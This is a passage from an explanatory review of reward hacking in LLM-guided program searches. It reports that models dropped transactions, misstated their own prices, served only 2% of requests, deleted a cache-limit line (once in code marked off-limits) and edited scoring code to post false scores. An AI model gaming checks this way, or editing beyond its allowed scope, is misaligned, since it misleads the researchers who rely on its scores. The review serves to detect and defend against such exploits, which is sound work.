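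These failures were honest mistakes. Huang and colleagues argue that the same setup should also stop the exploits that Lin and colleagues found:

- A separate program measures the time from a request to the finished response, so work in a hidden queue either adds to the delay or arrives too late to give the right output.
- The timing and accuracy programs run in their own processes, which puts them out of the kernel's reach.
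- The rest of the model uses each output immediately, and the inputs keep changing, so a stored answer soon causes errors.

The argument is plausible, but Huang and colleagues base it on the system's design and do not report testing the system against known exploits. It seems strongest for timing tricks and stored answers, and weaker for lower numerical precision, because a small loss of accuracy may not show up in a model's test results.

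Full-framework scoring also gives a weak signal about each kernel. Repeated measurements of response time varied by about 1%, and Huang and colleagues allow a slowdown of up to 2%. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the response time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A search could use the faster isolated tests to screen thousands of candidates and run the full framework only on the few it might keep.

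## Re-running the winners of program searches

The kernel audits looked at finished programs, while a study from IBM Research followed whole searches, which shows how often an exploit ends up as the winner. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed the logs of 600 searches. They had run three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, using GPT-5 mini and 200 candidates per search. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

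Oved and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether search justified the tokens it used, so they divided each method's best score by the best score that independent sampling reached with the same number of tokens. Because an exploit on either side would spoil this comparison, they re-ran leading programs from both sides and checked whether each had done the whole task. They went through each search in order and re-ran a candidate only if its recorded score beat the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200.

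| Task | What the scorer accepted | Searches with such a winner | Lead over independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules that leave out transactions | 3 of 120 | Fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 | Changed by less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 | Fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | Programs that serve 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | Unaffected, because a gate had removed them |
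| Circle packing | Nothing | 0 of 120 | Unaffected |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing | 0 of 120 | Unaffected |

A lead of 1.02 means a score 2% higher than that of independent sampling. The table gives the lead for the method that changed most. Seven Cloudcast winners failed to run again, so the audit covers the other 113.

### One transaction from each workload

In the transaction task, a program orders a database's transactions to reduce the time they spend waiting for each other. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The scorer uses three workloads of 100 transactions each.

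AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 99. Its makespan was 46 and its score was 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386.

The scorer already had a validity check. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same searches, explains that the check tested only whether the returned list was a permutation of its own entries. A list containing a single transaction therefore passed. When the researchers counted how many of the 300 transactions each schedule included, AdaEvolve's lead disappeared almost entirely.

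OpenEvolve's best program used a milder version of the exploit. It dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads, for a lead of 1.14. A 14% gain looks like an ordinary good result, so it is less likely than a fivefold gain to prompt someone to read the code. The coverage check cut this lead to 1.02 as well. EvoX's lead stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners scheduled every transaction.

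The exploit also spread within searches. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of the candidates had the same score. Oved and colleagues found only exploits near the top of the rankings in the three affected searches, so they had to drop those searches from the corrected comparison.

Most published comparisons are based on one to three runs of each method. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches ended with the one-transaction program, so a team that ran only three of those searches would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it.

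### A metric with too little weight

PRISM is a scheduler for servers that run language models. Oved and colleagues give its score as the sum of a performance term and a success rate, the share of requests served. PRISM had far more degenerate winners than any other task, even though its scorer measured whether requests were served, which the exploits neglected.

The sizes of the two terms may explain this. Valid winners scored about 26, and a success rate expressed as a fraction can contribute at most 1. Serving 2% of requests instead of all of them lowers a program's score by 0.98 points, which an increase of about 4% in the performance term would offset.

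A gate on the success rate removed all 22 of these winners and needed no new measurements, because the figures were already in the logs. Without the gate, the top program would have been an exploit under all three search methods.

### Prices that the candidate supplied

Cloudcast plans how to copy data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The data travel in partitions, and a plan lists the network links each partition should take. Oved and colleagues checked what fraction of the required partitions arrived and found two winners that had sent nothing, although neither had ever led the comparison.

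Two other winners delivered the data and passed. They had gained their scores from how the simulator calculates cost. It reads the price of each link from the candidate's plan, not from the task's network description. If a plan sends 100 gigabytes over a link that costs 9 cents per gigabyte, the true cost is $9. But if the plan lists the price as 1 cent per gigabyte, the simulator records a cost of $1.

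Running the program again gives the same false price, so that alone could not expose the exploit. The researchers found it only by comparing the submitted links with the real network. One of the two programs had been the best EvoX result for the task, and removing it lowered EvoX's lead from 1.08 to 1.05.

Coverage and cost are less independent in this scorer than they look. They measure different qualities, and a candidate cannot change the code that computes them, but the candidate writes the data that the cost calculation uses. Adding more metrics that rely on the candidate's data would not help. If the scorer also estimated transfer time from link speeds listed in the plan, a candidate that can invent prices could invent speeds too, and both metrics would improve together even if separate code computed them.

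The old transaction check had a related weakness, because it took its list of required transactions from the candidate's schedule. GPU kernels that replaced the timing functions also gave the scorer false data. A safer scorer accepts only the candidate's decisions, such as which links to use or which transaction runs first, and gets everything else from its own records.

One added condition was enough for transactions and PRISM because it counted what the exploits had left out. In Cloudcast, the coverage condition counted only partitions, so a plan with false prices can still pass by delivering every partition.

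### The same tasks with other models

In one geometry task, a program packs circles into a square, and in the other, it arranges points in a triangle. Their scorers check the submitted arrangement directly. The Heilbronn scorer, for example, rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle. A geometric arrangement is also easy to verify in full, since the scorer can calculate the result from the coordinates alone.

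Agents can still game such tasks, though. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tested circle packing with agents that could read files, run code and edit a working copy of the project, including the scoring code. When the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, ran without a check for exploits, the highest recorded scores exceeded ten billion. The best valid score was about 2.636.

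Scores of that size are easy to reject. The circles cannot cover more than the whole square, which limits the sum of their 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers excluded everything above 3. But a false score of 2.65 would be below both limits and still beat every valid result in the experiment.

In other runs from the same paper, a second agent read each program's code and excluded suspected exploits from the pool of parents. This reviewer flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none of the programs written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Each setup had only two runs, and the flags came from a language model, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that a scorer can appear sound until a more capable model exploits it.

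Oved and colleagues also saw differences between models when they repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 transaction winners they checked had scheduled every transaction. If the exploit were as common with Gemini as with GPT-5 mini (3 in 120), the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so the models probably differ, but luck could explain the result. With Gemini too, three Cloudcast winners misreported their prices.

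### A cache policy that kept everything

A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read in a key-value cache, which can use a lot of memory when the text is long. An eviction policy determines which parts of the cache to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies. The scorer measured how well a model answered questions about long texts after the policy had reduced its cache.

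Two of their searches produced policies that kept the entire cache when asked to discard 88% of it. Both policies scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache.

This happened because the language model had deleted part of one line of code. The original code moved the k most important tokens to the end of the list and returned only those k. Without the deleted part, the policy returned every token. Neither the surrounding software nor the scorer checked how many tokens the policy returned.

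The researchers closed this gap with a one-line check that the number of tokens kept equals the number allowed. They then restored the missing instruction in both policies and tested them again. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, while the best policy from their other searches scored 84.6.

Memory use would have been a good second metric here. Skipping the work in a GPU kernel usually saves memory, but the work in this task is to save memory, so a policy that skips it uses more. A strict token limit also avoids having to choose a weight. The exploit uses 100% of the cache instead of 12%. To rank the policy that scores 84.6 above the exploit, a weighted sum would have to deduct at least 0.125 points of accuracy for each extra percentage point of memory. To rank the policy that scores 27.0 above it, the sum would have to deduct at least 0.78 points.

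A similar failure occurred in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073 the search had found a genuine policy that scored within about half a point of the researchers' best. By round 1,264 a new leader with the same score as the full cache had replaced that policy, which the search then discarded. The language model had again removed the instruction that limits the list, this time in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. Poudel and colleagues attribute both failures to an output condition that the scorer did not enforce.

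The strengthened scorer rejects a violation as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. It also requires the chosen tokens to be distinct and present in the original text. Policies that keep whole blocks of tokens cannot always match the limit exactly, so the researchers use a looser rule for them. They also propose a separate check for policies that keep everything.

### Restricting what the search can edit

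Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits automated search partly because correctness is easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled all the tasks it received. The transaction task comes from a benchmark that this research group assembled, but the task's scorer did not include an equivalent check, even though one was simple to write.

Cheng and colleagues recommend combining several signals, adding adversarial tests, and limiting what a candidate can change. They saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only selected parts. The program that deleted a memory limit and the Cloudcast program that left out data both came from full rewrites. They suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code the model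 has no reason to change.

The cache experiments show that this advice depends on the search software. Cheng and colleagues expected code outside the marked region to be safe from small edits. Poudel and colleagues found that the version of OpenEvolve they used applied small edits outside the region, and that its standard prompt never mentioned the markers. They estimate that rejecting these edits would take about ten lines of code.

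To keep programs from fitting the tests too closely, the Berkeley researchers also recommend varied workloads, a separate validation set and a penalty for long programs, which discourages hard-coded answers. In an experiment on scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines, training on only one pattern of machine availability made the policy worse on new patterns.

The amount of feedback also affects the results. On the same task, the search cut costs by 7.7% when the model saw only the total cost, by 13.0% when it saw the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it saw a detailed breakdown of every scenario. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting. Detailed feedback may also help a model pass a test without doing the task, as when insecure code got perfect scores in the Harmony Harness study.

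### Exploits outside the checks

Re-running a winner reveals only the faults that someone checks for. Oved and colleagues checked coverage and prices, so a schedule that included every transaction but broke some other rule could still have passed. They recommend recording a coverage figure for every candidate during the search, which would make later audits easier but would still miss violations of other rules.

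Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much an audit's result depends on which model looks for exploits. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for the repairs. A language model tried to write changes that passed the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan compared how each change that passed behaved with how the correct repair behaved. Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit for 22.4% of the tasks. On the same tests, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three attempts.

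Repeating the audit with the same model also helped. Each attempt by Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks, but the three together found 35. These counts include any difference in behaviour from the correct repair, and some of these differences may be harmless. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, so the gap between the models remains.

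Checks added after an audit can also be wrong. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct repair. Such a test would eliminate honest candidates if it were used as a gate in a program search. Using another language model to evaluate the new tests was unreliable, since it classified seven vulnerable tasks as now secure when only one was. Rajan found these errors by running each test on both the correct repair and the exploit it was supposed to catch. A team can do the same before adding any new gate to a scorer.
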